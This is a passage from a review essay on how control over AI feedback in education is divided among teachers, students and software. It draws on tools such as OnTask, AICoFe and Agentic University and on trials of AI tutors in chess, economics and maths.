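We therefore can't infer from the 47% how often students are in control. Alfredo and colleagues partly acknowledge this, suggesting that teachers may often control intelligent tutoring systems and advising designers to state clearly who the intended users are. Their figures on involvement suggest the same imbalance. Students took part in 71% of the studies and teachers in 59%, but students actively influenced the design in only 19%, compared with 39% for teachers.

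Some writers choose either the teacher or the student. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), a framework for training schoolteachers, interprets the chart as a case for high automation in which the teacher keeps control over consequential decisions. That choice is natural in a guide for teachers, but a guide for students could give students that control and still be consistent with the chart.

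It would be better to draw separate charts for the teacher and the student. A teacher might gladly automate writing 28 hints about linear equations if she could still correct the results. For the 14-year-old, solving 3x + 5 = 20 is more like playing the piano, because the point is to learn to do it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates Shneiderman's argument, says the right balance depends partly on where human learning matters most. A tutor in the right quadrant for the teacher could therefore be in the wrong one for her student.

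Even two charts would be too coarse, because they might show a student as having high control when she controls her hint button but cannot question her mastery estimate. Under the four powers, these are separate kinds of control.

### Who starts the feedback?

OnTask gives the instructor nearly all the power to initiate feedback. According to OnTask's manual, she begins with a table with one row per student, which can combine records from the course website, her own observations and students' questionnaire answers. She then writes a message, parts of which appear only if a condition is true. For example, students who watched fewer than two of the week's four videos might get a paragraph about catching up, while the rest get a harder exercise. The software checks each row and assembles that student's version of the message.

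The software produces the individual messages, but this is still teacher-led control because the instructor sets the rules. *OnTask* (Pardo, Bartimote et al., 2018) presents such rules as a way to connect data with personalised support. An instructor can also explain exactly why a student received a particular paragraph, which is harder with advice from a language model. Students influence the messages only through the information they supply. A student who gets stuck on Tuesday cannot use OnTask to request a message before the instructor sends them on Friday.

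*AISSA* (Becerra, Gomez and Cobos, 2026) describes a tool at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid that comments on students' slides before an oral presentation. The student uploads her draft, and one to three minutes later she receives a score from 1 to 5 on each criterion, with advice on how to improve. The teacher influences what the feedback covers by writing the criteria, but doesn't decide when it arrives.

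In a pilot with 46 final-year engineering students, AISSA processed 90 slide decks, about two per student, at six or seven US cents each. Students said in interviews that they uploaded drafts, revised them and uploaded them again. Few teachers could comment on two drafts from every student in the days before a deadline. This supports the argument that teachers are too slow to start every piece of feedback, though the pilot had no comparison group and did not test whether the presentations improved.

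Control can also be split within one lesson. *ClassAid* (2026) describes a system for programming classes in which students can ask an AI assistant for help and the assistant can also offer help unasked. Over two programming tasks, students submitted 547 questions and the software offered unrequested help 394 times. Students and the software's rules therefore both determined when help was given. The figures don't show which of the 394 offers were well timed and which interrupted a student who was about to solve the problem.

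### Who decides what the data mean?

OnTask's rules also depend on interpretations of student behavior. For example, a rule that sends a catching-up message to anyone who has watched fewer than two videos is based on the assumption that those students are behind. A student who read the textbook instead will get that message by mistake, unless the instructor has thought to ask about reading. With some other tools, teachers interpret the information more immediately. Lumilo, for example, is a pair of smart glasses that shows a teacher which students seem to be struggling.

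*Human-Centred Development of Indicators for Self-Service Learning Analytics* (Joarder and Chatti, 2026) presents the Indicator Editor, a tool that lets both teachers and students design their own indicators. An indicator is a measure calculated from learning data, such as the average number of days between a student's visits to the course website. Usually the developers choose the data, the calculation and the chart, and everyone else sees only the result. With the Indicator Editor, a student who thinks website visits are a poor measure of her effort could build an indicator from her completed exercises instead, if the system records them.

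Joarder and Chatti asked 15 students and teachers to think aloud while using the tool, then interviewed them. The study explored how people felt about having control but did not compare teachers' interpretations with students'. The tool is for people who already know something about data analysis and visualisation, which probably excludes most 14-year-olds and many teachers. Joarder and Chatti recommend different levels of control for different users.

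A more basic problem is that two people can build different indicators from the same records. A student's indicator might show steady work while her teacher's shows a decline since October. If they share their steps, the Indicator Editor helps each of them see how the other reached a conclusion, but it can't determine which indicator the school should act on.

Students using AISSA decide when to start, but they have little privacy. The teacher dashboard records how often each student logs in and uploads slides, and how long she spends reviewing earlier feedback, and it compares her activity with the class average. Teachers can also open each student's own dashboard (Becerra, Gomez and colleagues, 2026, *AISSA Demo*). The activity counts are as ambiguous as hint requests, because a student who uploads slides five times in an evening might be careful or lost.

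### Who can change or reject it?

In Pair-Up, the AI recommends which students should move from working alone to working with a partner, and the teacher can accept or reject each pair. Researchers have also asked teachers directly how much control they want. In *Pair-Up*, Yang, Echeverria and colleagues tried out prototypes in 22 class sessions with five teachers and 199 students.

*Surveying teachers' preferences and boundaries regarding human-AI control in dynamic pairing*, a related study by Yang, Lawrence and colleagues, asked 54 maths teachers about possible arrangements. The teachers liked the idea of an AI that proposed pairs and explained its reasons. They were reluctant to let it pair students automatically or override a pair the teacher had chosen. On the old ten-level scale, they wanted something close to level 5, where the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if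 the person approves.

Their reasons seem to have had a lot to do with responsibility. Lawrence and Echeverria (2023), in *How Teachers Conceptualise Shared Control With an AI Co-Orchestration*, drew on design work with 76 middle-school maths teachers. According to Alfredo and colleagues' summary, the teachers felt responsible for decisions they made with the AI's help and tended to put their own judgement ahead of its recommendations. Alfredo and colleagues see a possible drawback in this, since a teacher who must answer for every accepted pair has another task.

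All these findings concern how control is divided between teachers and AI, and the preferences reported are those of teachers. They show what teachers would accept, which affects whether the tool gets used, but they don't show that teachers choose better pairs than students would. A student may know that her proposed partner does all the work himself or has been unkind to her. When Lawrence, Guo and colleagues (2022) revised the design with teachers, they included students among those who might share control, but in the final design the teacher still decides whether to accept a pairing.

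AICoFe gives teachers much finer control. Becerra, Palma and Cobos (2026), in *AICoFe*, describe how it works for oral presentations, again in Madrid. Classmates and teachers score a student's presentation and write comments. Three language models then each draft feedback from that material, covering strengths, weaknesses and a plan of action. The teacher picks sentences or paragraphs from the drafts, combines and edits them, and sends the result to the student. A log shows how much of the final text came from each model and how much the teacher changed. (Tutors supervising Google's LearnLM had a similar power to check its messages before students saw them.)

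The current deployment involves about 80 students and five teachers. If the teachers divide the work evenly, each has 16 students and must read 48 drafts, or 144 paragraphs, for one round of presentations, in addition to the classmates' comments. That is manageable once a term but would be unworkable for daily algebra exercises.

Teachers also influence AICoFe's feedback before it is drafted, because the developers trained the models on 50 earlier cases in which teachers had reviewed and corrected the feedback. This training might leave teachers less to correct over time, but it would also make the preferences of one group of teachers the starting point for everyone else.

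AICoFe lets students give their views, but no procedure obliges the teacher to change anything in response. A student assesses her own presentation on the same criteria as other people, and the dashboard then shows how her scores differ from theirs. She can also report whether she agrees with the feedback and finds it useful, which helps the developers evaluate the system.

In AISSA, students see the AI's advice without a teacher approving it first. The teacher can also score the work on the same criteria, and the student then sees both sets of scores side by side. Students can ignore the advice, and several said they had done so deliberately when a suggestion conflicted with their plans for the design or the talk. This seems sensible because the decisions were about their own slides, though some of them may have been wrong. Becerra and colleagues plan to test whether students who follow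 the advice selectively do better than those who follow all of it or none.

The two Madrid tools would be a good basis for directly comparing teacher-led and student-led control, because they come from the same research group and deal with the same kind of assignment. At present, however, they differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison, including whether the feedback arrives before or after the presentation.

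### When the learner has the last word

The clearest example of a student's veto comes from a system without a teacher. *Agentic University* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of AI programs that plan a course around an adult learner's goal, teach it and test her along the way. If she has difficulty, three separately prompted language models assess her work. The system may then propose an extra lesson before the difficult topic or more practice after it, but it changes her course only after she confirms.

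The student can also correct what the system has recorded about her goals, background and available time. This control matters, since one person the developers interviewed had found that AI tools discounted the person's earlier science training because of a humanities label. But the system estimates what she can do from her test results, and correcting her background doesn't change those estimates. They stay on her record even if she refuses the remedy the system suggests.

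Fan and colleagues compared Agentic University with GenMentor, another AI learning system, in a trial with 32 adults aged 18 to 30. Over about 54 hours, the average score on a 50-point test rose by 12.19 points in the Agentic University group and 5.61 in the GenMentor group. Neither group had a teacher, so the trial compared two forms of student control. Agentic University users approved changes that the system proposed, while GenMentor users pressed a button to request a new path. Agentic University also offered videos and practical projects, while GenMentor offered text and quizzes, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to who started the changes.

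A smaller result may be more relevant to control. Thirteen of the 16 people using Agentic University reported that their path had been revised, compared with seven of the 16 using GenMentor. One plausible explanation is that many learners will accept extra help when it's offered but won't seek it out. If so, it might work well for some students if the software or the teacher proposed help and the student decided whether to take it. The trial wasn't designed to test that idea, and it's also possible that fewer GenMentor users needed a revision.

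Fan and colleagues leave the involvement of human educators to future work. It is easy to let students veto an extra lesson when the only other party is software. In a school, however, a teacher might have good reasons to insist on the lesson, and the system has no procedure for resolving that disagreement.

### Who can switch it off?

Designers have given less thought to letting students stop the collection or sharing of their data. In AICoFe, video recording of students is optional and requires their consent. AISSA's users learn in advance that their slides will go to an outside company's server, and the developers tell them to leave out personal information. This notice helps students decide what to upload, but it doesn't let them refuse the transfer and still use the tool.

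In ClassAid, instructors choose whether the assistant's replies guide a student's thinking or deal more directly with the code. During the class described above, an instructor and two teaching assistants changed this setting for everyone eight times. They also reviewed the logs of 46 students, often because a student kept asking for answers, and changed the setting individually for 22 of them. This form of teacher control seems manageable during a class, since the staff adjusted the assistant's general behaviour and the assistant wrote the more than 1,100 messages.

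General chatbots have a similar switch, but students control it. OpenAI introduced study mode in ChatGPT in July 2025. It steers the chatbot towards questions, hints and step-by-step explanations instead of immediate answers, and users can turn it on or off mid-conversation. At launch, parents and schools could not lock it on. Google's Guided Learning in Gemini and Anthropic's learning mode in Claude also launched that year as options for users to select.

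Those were the arrangements at launch, and a company can change them in any update, so a school that wants to rely on such a mode should check what its own licence allows. A teacher who can only switch the whole chatbot on or off for a class has much less control than one who can keep students in study mode, because the first teacher must choose between unrestricted help and none.

Even a perfect lock would cover only school-managed accounts. A student who tires of hints at home can open a personal account, or another company's chatbot, and ask for the answer. The lock could therefore work well in a supervised lesson but would do little for homework. Making the official tool stricter might also reduce what the teacher knows, if students switch to tools whose logs she can't see. Outside the classroom, a teacher's control over the official tool depends partly on whether students find it worth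 using.

The table shows who holds each power in ordinary use. "Stop" means stopping the feedback, because most of these designs include little detail about stopping the data collection behind it.

| System | Start | Stop | Interpret | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnTask | Instructor, through rules and messages | Instructor; a student can only ignore the message | Instructor, using some data that students supply | Instructor |
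| Pair-Up | AI suggests a pair | Teacher, by declining | Teacher, with the AI's recommendation | Teacher |
| ClassAid | Student asks, or the software offers | Instructor can restrict the kind of help | Instructor reviews the logs | Instructor changes the setting for a class or a student |
| AICoFe | Teacher sends the feedback | Teacher can withhold a draft; student can refuse video recording | Mainly the teacher; student adds a self-assessment | Teacher |
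| AISSA | Student uploads slides | Student, by not uploading | Both; teacher also sees activity logs | Student can ignore advice; teacher can add scores beside the AI's |
| Indicator Editor | Whoever builds the indicator | Whoever builds it | Whoever builds it | Whoever builds it, but only for that indicator |
| Agentic University | Software proposes changes to the path | Student can decline a change | Software diagnoses; student can correct her profile | Student, for changes to the path |
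| Chatbot study modes, as launched in 2025 | Student | Student | Student | Student, by leaving the mode |

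## Do students learn more when they decide when the AI helps?

A hint button helps a student only if she presses it at roughly the right moments. Researchers can test whether students do this by giving one group the button and letting a software rule decide when another group gets hints. Two recent experiments came close to this design and got opposite results. Chess players who could ask an AI for the best move improved less than half as much as players who couldn't. University students who could question an AI tutor throughout a study session scored higher than students who had to read alone for the first ten minutes.

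Both experiments compared student control with system control, so they are evidence about whether students time help better than a rule does. Because neither let a teacher decide when help arrived, they don't show whether students time it better than their teachers would.

This problem is older than chatbots, and education researchers call it the assistance dilemma. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) describes it as the tension between supporting students and withholding help so that they learn. In 2010, Leena Razzaq and Neil Heffernan found that students learned more from a maths tutor when they had to ask for hints than when it showed one after each error. *Monitoring accuracy and self-regulation when learning to play a chess endgame* (2005) gave some support to limits on students' choices. After each exercise, beginners picked moves to study again. Some could pick any number, while others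 had to pick at least two. The players with the minimum did better during the learning phase, though they still chose which moves to study.

### Twelve weeks of chess

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani reported the newer chess experiment in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). They recruited 216 chess-club members with at least a year of training, about half of them 18 or younger. The players trained at home for 12 weeks alongside their usual coaching. Glessmer (2026) writes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that coaches invited the players and reminded them to practise, and that each player could earn $10 plus up to $150 in bonuses.

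*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' page about their software, describes how the help worked. Each player faced a chess program set to her level. At a critical position, the software alerted her that there was a best move to find, without showing it. After she moved, the software either confirmed that she had found it or showed her the move she had missed and explained why it mattered. All the players received this help, and the researchers randomly chose some to also have a button that revealed the best move on demand, along with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

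After 12 weeks, players with the button had improved by 30% and players without it by 64%. The gap was still there in tests some weeks later, according to an article in Knowledge at Wharton based on an interview with Hamsa Bastani.

Players with the button had all the help the other group had, plus as many revealed moves as they wanted. The button therefore changed the amount of help as well as who started it, and it gave away the answer before the player had tried. Some press reports got this comparison wrong. PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help* said that both groups had the same overall amount of AI help and differed only in when they could get it, which presents a result about extra help as one about timing.

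Lynnette, the equation tutor, could produce the same contrast. Suppose it prompted every student who typed 3x = 25 to recheck the line, and gave half of them a button that entered the correct line, 3x = 15. If the students with the button learned less, they might have judged badly when to press it, or the button might have been a bad kind of help. Researchers could find out which by having the software reveal the same number of answers to the students without the button, at moments chosen by a rule.

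The chess data give some idea of how the harm came about. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that players asked for about five moves per game in the first week and 11 by the last. The losses came from requests in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Requests in trivial positions, or in positions far beyond the player's ability, made little difference. This fits the idea that asking for help replaced useful effort, but players chose when to ask, so the positions where they asked may have differed in other ways.

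Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would have cut a 64% improvement to about 49%. This rough calculation suggests that less practice explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Glessmer notes that both groups, including the players with the button, improved more than club players who had no access to the software. However, those club players weren't part of the study and may have differed from the volunteers.

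### Twenty-five minutes of economics

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected much the same result as in the chess experiment. Before collecting data, they registered the prediction that students would do better if they had to read on their own first. They then gave university students in a Berlin laboratory 25 minutes to study seven pages of an introductory economics textbook.

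One group had only the text. For the whole 25 minutes, a second group could also question a tutor based on GPT-4 that drew its answers from the course material. The remaining students got the same tutor after 10 minutes. Everyone then took a 25-question multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than students with only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between the two tutor groups was 0.21 SD. If the delay made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up in about 7% of such experiments (p = 0.066). The figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.42 SD, which is fairly good evidence that the delay didn't help and weaker evidence that it did harm.

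Students with free access read for an average of 5.7 minutes before asking their first question, then asked more as the session went on. Students in the delayed group asked many questions as soon as the tutor became available, then fewer over time. Fischer and colleagues think confusion had built up during the wait. That is plausible, since an unanswered question on page one can make page two harder to follow, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

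| | Chess | Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 216 club players | 334 university students |
| Setting | 12 weeks at home | One 25-minute session in a laboratory |
| Student control | Automatic alerts, plus a button that reveals the best move | AI tutor available throughout |
| System control | Automatic alerts only | AI tutor locked for 10 minutes, then available |
| What the test measured | Chess performance without help | Knowledge of the text just read |
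| Result | System control better: 64% against 30% | Student control better by 0.21 SD |

The chess figures are percentage improvements, while the economics figure is in standard deviations, so the table can't show which effect is larger.

### Did the chess players simply have longer to form bad habits?

The chess players' requests more than doubled over 12 weeks. Fischer and colleagues' experiment lasted only 25 minutes, which is hardly long enough for a habit like that to develop. Some of their students might have stopped reading first if the experiment had lasted a term.

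Still, length can't be the whole explanation, because other experiments have found harm within a single short task. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved people's results while they had it, but once the researchers took it away, they did worse on their own and gave up more readily. Because these experiments compared people who had AI help with people who had none, they don't show who should control that help.

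The benefit of being allowed to use AI doesn't necessarily fade within a week. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 210 US undergraduates had 35 minutes to learn about a topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.25 SD higher on a test straight afterwards than students forbidden to use it, and 0.27 SD higher about a week later. They also broke the rules more often during the first test, which may have inflated their scores slightly. Only 69% of the students allowed to use AI did so.

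The results over longer periods are more worrying. *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* examined unrestricted use of the chatbot during independent study. On a surprise test 45 days later, students who had used it scored 11 percentage points lower than students who had studied in traditional ways, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of the field. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The full loss on university-style high-stakes entrance exams took about two years to show. These students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and they reported their own starting dates, so the figures may partly reflect which students took it up early.

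A longer Berlin experiment might therefore have had a less positive result. But students who have access to AI for a term won't necessarily get the same results as the chess clubs, and what the AI does for them probably matters at least as much.

### Does it matter whether the help gives the answer?

The chess players were practising how to choose moves, and the button did that for them. An economics student who asked the tutor to explain a passage still had to understand the explanation and remember it for the test. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) similarly interprets the wider research as showing that learning depends partly on how the reasoning is divided between the person and the assistant.

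Some evidence directly supports this explanation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that in the experiments with 1,222 people, the later losses were concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Contractor and Reyes, who found a gain, report that 44% of their students with access used AI to explain difficult concepts and only 16% used it to draft answers. But in both cases, people chose what to ask. Someone who only wants to finish is more likely to ask for a solution, and would perhaps have learned less even without AI.

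In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by randomly varying how much the help revealed. Their 132 adult participants solved puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. One group could ask a simulated AI for the position of one object, another could ask for the positions of three, and a third had no help. Each request lowered the score for a solved puzzle by 0.2 points.

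After the help was removed, people who had been able to see three positions did about as well as the group that had never had help. People who had been able to see only one position did somewhat worse than the no-help group, although the evidence for that is weak (p = 0.08). The people who could see more answers did not learn least, which suggests that revealing answers wasn't what harmed learning. One position may have been too little to be useful but enough to interrupt a person's own reasoning. Nobody received an explanation in either version, so the experiment doesn't show how a good explanation compares with a revealed answer.

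In the Berlin data, students with unrestricted access used a smaller share of their questions to understand concepts than students who had to wait, and a larger share to get summaries and other memory aids. Both differences were only marginally significant, but they count against the idea that free access worked because students used it for deeper questions.

### Was the restriction a good one?

System control worked quite differently in the two experiments. The chess software responded to the position on the board and gave the player a problem worth thinking about. The Berlin experiment restricted students by time, regardless of how much they understood. A student who got stuck after two minutes had to wait another eight, as did one who had understood everything.

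So the results are compatible if students time help better than a crude rule does but worse than a good one. A rule that adapts to the student may also do better than a fixed rule in other parts of a course, such as choosing practice problems. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* describes a trial with close to 800 Taiwanese students, in which those who got problems chosen for them individually by software had better exam results than those who got a fixed sequence. Neither group chose its own problems.

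The Knowledge at Wharton article suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint, or limiting how many hints they can request in a session. The chess experiment tested neither idea. Thirty seconds on one problem is very different from ten minutes on a whole text, but the Berlin result is a good reason to test a delay before building it into a school's software.

Another possible restriction is to charge a small price for help, which leaves the decision with the student. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found, again with logic puzzles, that people asked for help more often when it cost less. People who asked for help also did worse after it ended. A price might therefore improve learning, but it may also be that weaker puzzle-solvers simply needed to ask more. To show that charging for hints improves learning, a study would need to compare later scores at different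 prices.

### Are some students better at deciding?

Having the button reduced learning for skilled chess players at least as much as for beginners. More motivated players, judged by how many hours a week they had spent on chess before the experiment, lost less, but even they learned less than similar players without the button. Hours of chess are only a rough measure of motivation, and they don't directly measure self-regulated learning.

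The economics students' results seem to support the view that self-regulation matters. Among those who said they rarely put off important work, access to the tutor raised scores by 0.35 SD. For students who cared less about avoiding boredom, the gain was 0.50 SD. But these figures combine both tutor groups and compare them with students who had only the text, so they show who may gain from an AI tutor but not who should decide when it is available. Fischer and colleagues warn that the samples were too small for firm conclusions about such subgroups.

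In the puzzle experiment, ability made a clearer difference. Stronger solvers asked for help later and more selectively. When the help revealed three positions, they correctly placed 2.56 more objects per minute than weaker solvers, compared with 1.46 more in the group without help. Student control could therefore widen the gap between strong and weak students even where the average score hardly changes.

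Results also varied with how often people asked for help. Wu and colleagues matched heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, with people of similar starting ability who had used none. On the final puzzles, the heavy users placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds, while their matches placed 4.99 correctly in 78 seconds. Light users did no worse than their matches. Digital Trends' *Students who use AI every day may be falling behind* reports a similar pattern in the OECD's PISA 2025 tests of 760,000 students, where those who used AI once or twice a week outscored both daily users and non-users. Neither comparison randomly assigned how often people used AI, so moderate use may partly be a sign that a student was already good at managing her work.

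Students in the Berlin laboratory also needed less self-regulation because they sat in separate cubicles and couldn't open other websites or finish early. (The researchers excluded two who managed to keep the tutor or the text open during the test.) A chess player at home in the evening had no such support. The Berlin experiment was more like a supervised lesson than homework, so its good result for student control may not extend to students working alone at home.

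The content of the help seems the strongest of these explanations. When a button makes the decision a student is supposed to be practising, she can skip the practice, and over 12 weeks she can get used to skipping it. The clumsy ten-minute wait probably explains much of the rest. To separate these effects, researchers would need to vary who starts the help independently of whether it reveals the answer, and follow the students for at least a term.

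### Limits that teachers help to set

Teachers can also restrict AI help in advance and leave the timing to students. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested such restrictions with nearly 1,000 high-school maths students in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a different topic that the class had already covered, and students then spent the remaining time on practice problems (The Hechinger Report, *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, 2024).

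The researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms to practise with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a guarded version, or with no AI. The guarded chatbot gave hints instead of answers and used instructions written with teachers' input. Students in both AI groups decided when to ask for help, so the trial doesn't compare letting students choose the timing with letting teachers choose it.

During practice, students with the plain chatbot got grades 48% higher than students without AI, and those with the guarded chatbot got grades 127% higher. In the exam afterwards, which students took without AI, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had never had it. The guarded-chatbot group scored about the same as the group without AI, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* also reports. The restrictions seem to have removed most of the harm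 but produced no measurable gain in the exam, so a teacher who saw only the practice grades would have overestimated how much the guarded chatbot helped students learn.

We can't attribute the difference between the chatbots to the hints alone, because the guarded version was also given the correct solutions. The plain version answered the maths problems correctly only about half the time, and its method was wrong in 42% of cases, so some students who used it may have learned mistakes. Newer models make far fewer errors in school maths, so that part of the harm is probably smaller now, but students are also more tempted to copy from a chatbot that is nearly always right.

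Teachers had a larger role in an after-school English programme in Benin City, Nigeria, described in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025). The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks to students aged about 15. Students worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor and not just supply answers. The pairs then asked whatever they liked while the teacher walked around and kept them on task. At the end, the class discussed what they had learned and what had gone wrong.

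Teachers started each session and could step in, but students started most of the individual exchanges. This division looks sensible for a class of about 30, since the teacher had to prepare one good prompt rather than approve hundreds of replies.

The researchers chose participants at random from students who had volunteered. Those offered a place scored 0.23 SD higher in English than those who weren't, and 0.21 SD higher on the school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year's work. Students who were already doing well gained the most. San Martin and Sajid (2025) later checked *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure from the data and code, so the calculations appear sound.

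But the comparison group had no after-school programme. Students with a place were offered 18 extra hours of English, a teacher's attention and a partner to work with, as well as the chatbot, and the trial can't show how much each contributed. Fischer and colleagues go too far when they describe it as showing that GPT-4 improved results only when combined with teacher guidance, because no group used the chatbot without guidance. The Nigerian result does show that a teacher-guided programme can work. A follow-up could test the value of the guidance by running the same sessions for everyone and giving only half the groups the teacher's prompts and supervision.

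### Feeling in control

Students may feel more in control without learning more. *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (Qin, Hao and colleagues, 2025) measured both in a randomised trial with undergraduates in Beijing. One group attended a lecture by a human teacher. Another watched recorded videos and could open a separate chatbot. The third had an AI lecturer that students could pause and interrupt with questions. All three groups had the same slides and script, and the AI spoke in a synthetic copy of the teacher's voice.

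The researchers asked students whether they could decide things like their pace and how to use their time. Students with the AI lecturer reported more control than either of the other groups. They also scored about 13 percentage points higher on the test than students in the human teacher's lecture. This is one of the few comparisons that include a group under teacher control, since the human lecturer set the pace for the whole room. But it tested control over a lecture, not over feedback, and the AI group also differed in who was teaching and how easily students could ask questions.

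The video group would be the best test of whether students who feel more in control also learn more, but the paper reports that group's results inconsistently. According to the text, the AI group outperformed the video group by 11 percentage points. In the table, the video group instead outperformed the human-taught group by 11 points, which would put it less than 2 points behind the AI group. The paper's conclusion fits the table better, because it claims an advantage for the AI group over the video group only in perceived control. If the table is right, the video group felt noticeably less in control than the AI group but learned almost as much.

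Across all 125 students analyzed, those who felt more in control tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.23, so felt control accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores. Students who reported better self-regulation before the trial also felt more in control during it. Qin and colleagues cite earlier reviews with similar results, in which giving learners more control tended to raise satisfaction and engagement but improved measured learning only modestly.

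In Berlin, students who had to wait for the tutor enjoyed preparing for the test more than students with only the text, and both tutor groups became more confident by about the same amount. But only the group with free access clearly scored higher. The Turkish students misjudged their learning too. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think it had made them learn less, and those with the guarded version thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they hadn't.

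The chess players were better judges of how the tips affected them. Many with the button said it reduced their sense of accomplishment, and they knew they were using it too much. When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% picked no tips at all, more than picked any other option. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to remove the temptation. Software could let students do that themselves by locking the button before a session starts. They would still control when they get help, but they would decide before they are stuck, when restraint is easier. The chess experiment didn't offer players that choice.

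## Does it help when a teacher checks AI feedback before students see it?

A teacher can read each message the AI writes and change or reject it before the student sees it, instead of setting limits in advance. An obvious test of whether this helps is to compare AI feedback that a teacher has checked with AI feedback that nobody has checked. The best-known trials instead compare tutors who have AI help with tutors who don't. They show what AI adds to a human tutor, but they don't test whether a tutor's involvement improves the AI's feedback.

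### Seventeen tutors and 3,617 drafts

Google and Eedi describe the most closely supervised of these trials in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 and involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 from five UK schools, along with 17 tutors who were all qualified teachers. The AI was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching.

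1. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get prewritten hints and 74 to get tutoring by online chat.
2. When a student in the chat group got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform alerted a tutor. It then decided at random whether the tutor would write to the student herself or supervise LearnLM.
3. In a supervised session, LearnLM drafted each message. It had the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, and its instructions were to ask guiding questions without revealing the answer.
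4. The tutor approved the draft, edited it or wrote a new one, and sent it only when she would have been happy to send it as her own.
5. After the session the student tried the same question again, and later moved on to the next unit.

In both kinds of chat, the student could cancel and the tutor made the final decision on every message, so the comparison is between tutors with and without AI drafts. Only the hint group was under system control.

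LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 76.4% of them unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, usually to delete an emoji. When they did edit, the median change was 59 characters, or roughly ten words.

Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, at 44.3% (about 410 edits). LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer, and tutors often let the student move on. Another 33.6% of edits made the facts or the context clearer, and 19.5% changed the tone. Students could cancel a session at any time, and LearnLM was instructed to let them go if they asked, but someone evidently still needed to notice when a student had had enough.

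Reviewers found no harmful content and only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one, LearnLM told a student he had answered "certain" when he had answered "impossible". Another had a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence. This count comes from a review of the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, so it leaves out any wrong message a tutor approved without noticing. To judge how well the tutors checked, we would also need to know how many errors they missed.

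The table gives the learning results, adjusted for students' earlier performance. Each range in brackets is a 95% credible interval, meaning it has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under the researchers' statistical model.

| What the student got right after the help | Prewritten hint | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM | Supervised LearnLM minus tutor alone, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
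| The same question, on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | +1.8 [−1.7, +5.4] |
| Any later attempt in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | +0.4 [−2.5, +3.3] |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | +5.5 [−1.4, +12.4] |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat the hints at correcting the original mistake. The most interesting result is the 5.5-point advantage on new topics, about one extra correct answer for every 18 students, because students had to solve that question without help. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better, so the result is promising but could still be chance. It also covers only students who started the next unit on the same day. But the true advantage may be larger, since several tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM and could have used them when working alone.

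### What did the checking add?

No group in the trial got LearnLM's messages unchecked, so the trial doesn't measure what the checking added. The tutors' checking might have raised the result on the next unit from, say, 60% to 66%, made no difference, or even lowered it. Many of their pacing edits spared a student another question about why an answer was right, and some of those questions might have helped with the next topic.

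The researchers had a good reason to leave this group out, because they were testing a new system on children and wanted a qualified adult to be responsible for every message. After a first trial with no harmful drafts, a group that receives unchecked messages should be easier to justify, at least for ungraded practice with a tutor on call.

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of second-language writing by Khojasteh and others that compared feedback from a teacher alone, from AI alone and from both. Students who got both improved most in coherence and grammar. But they may simply have received more feedback, so this study doesn't cleanly test the effect of a teacher checking AI feedback either.

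### Tutors who ask for suggestions

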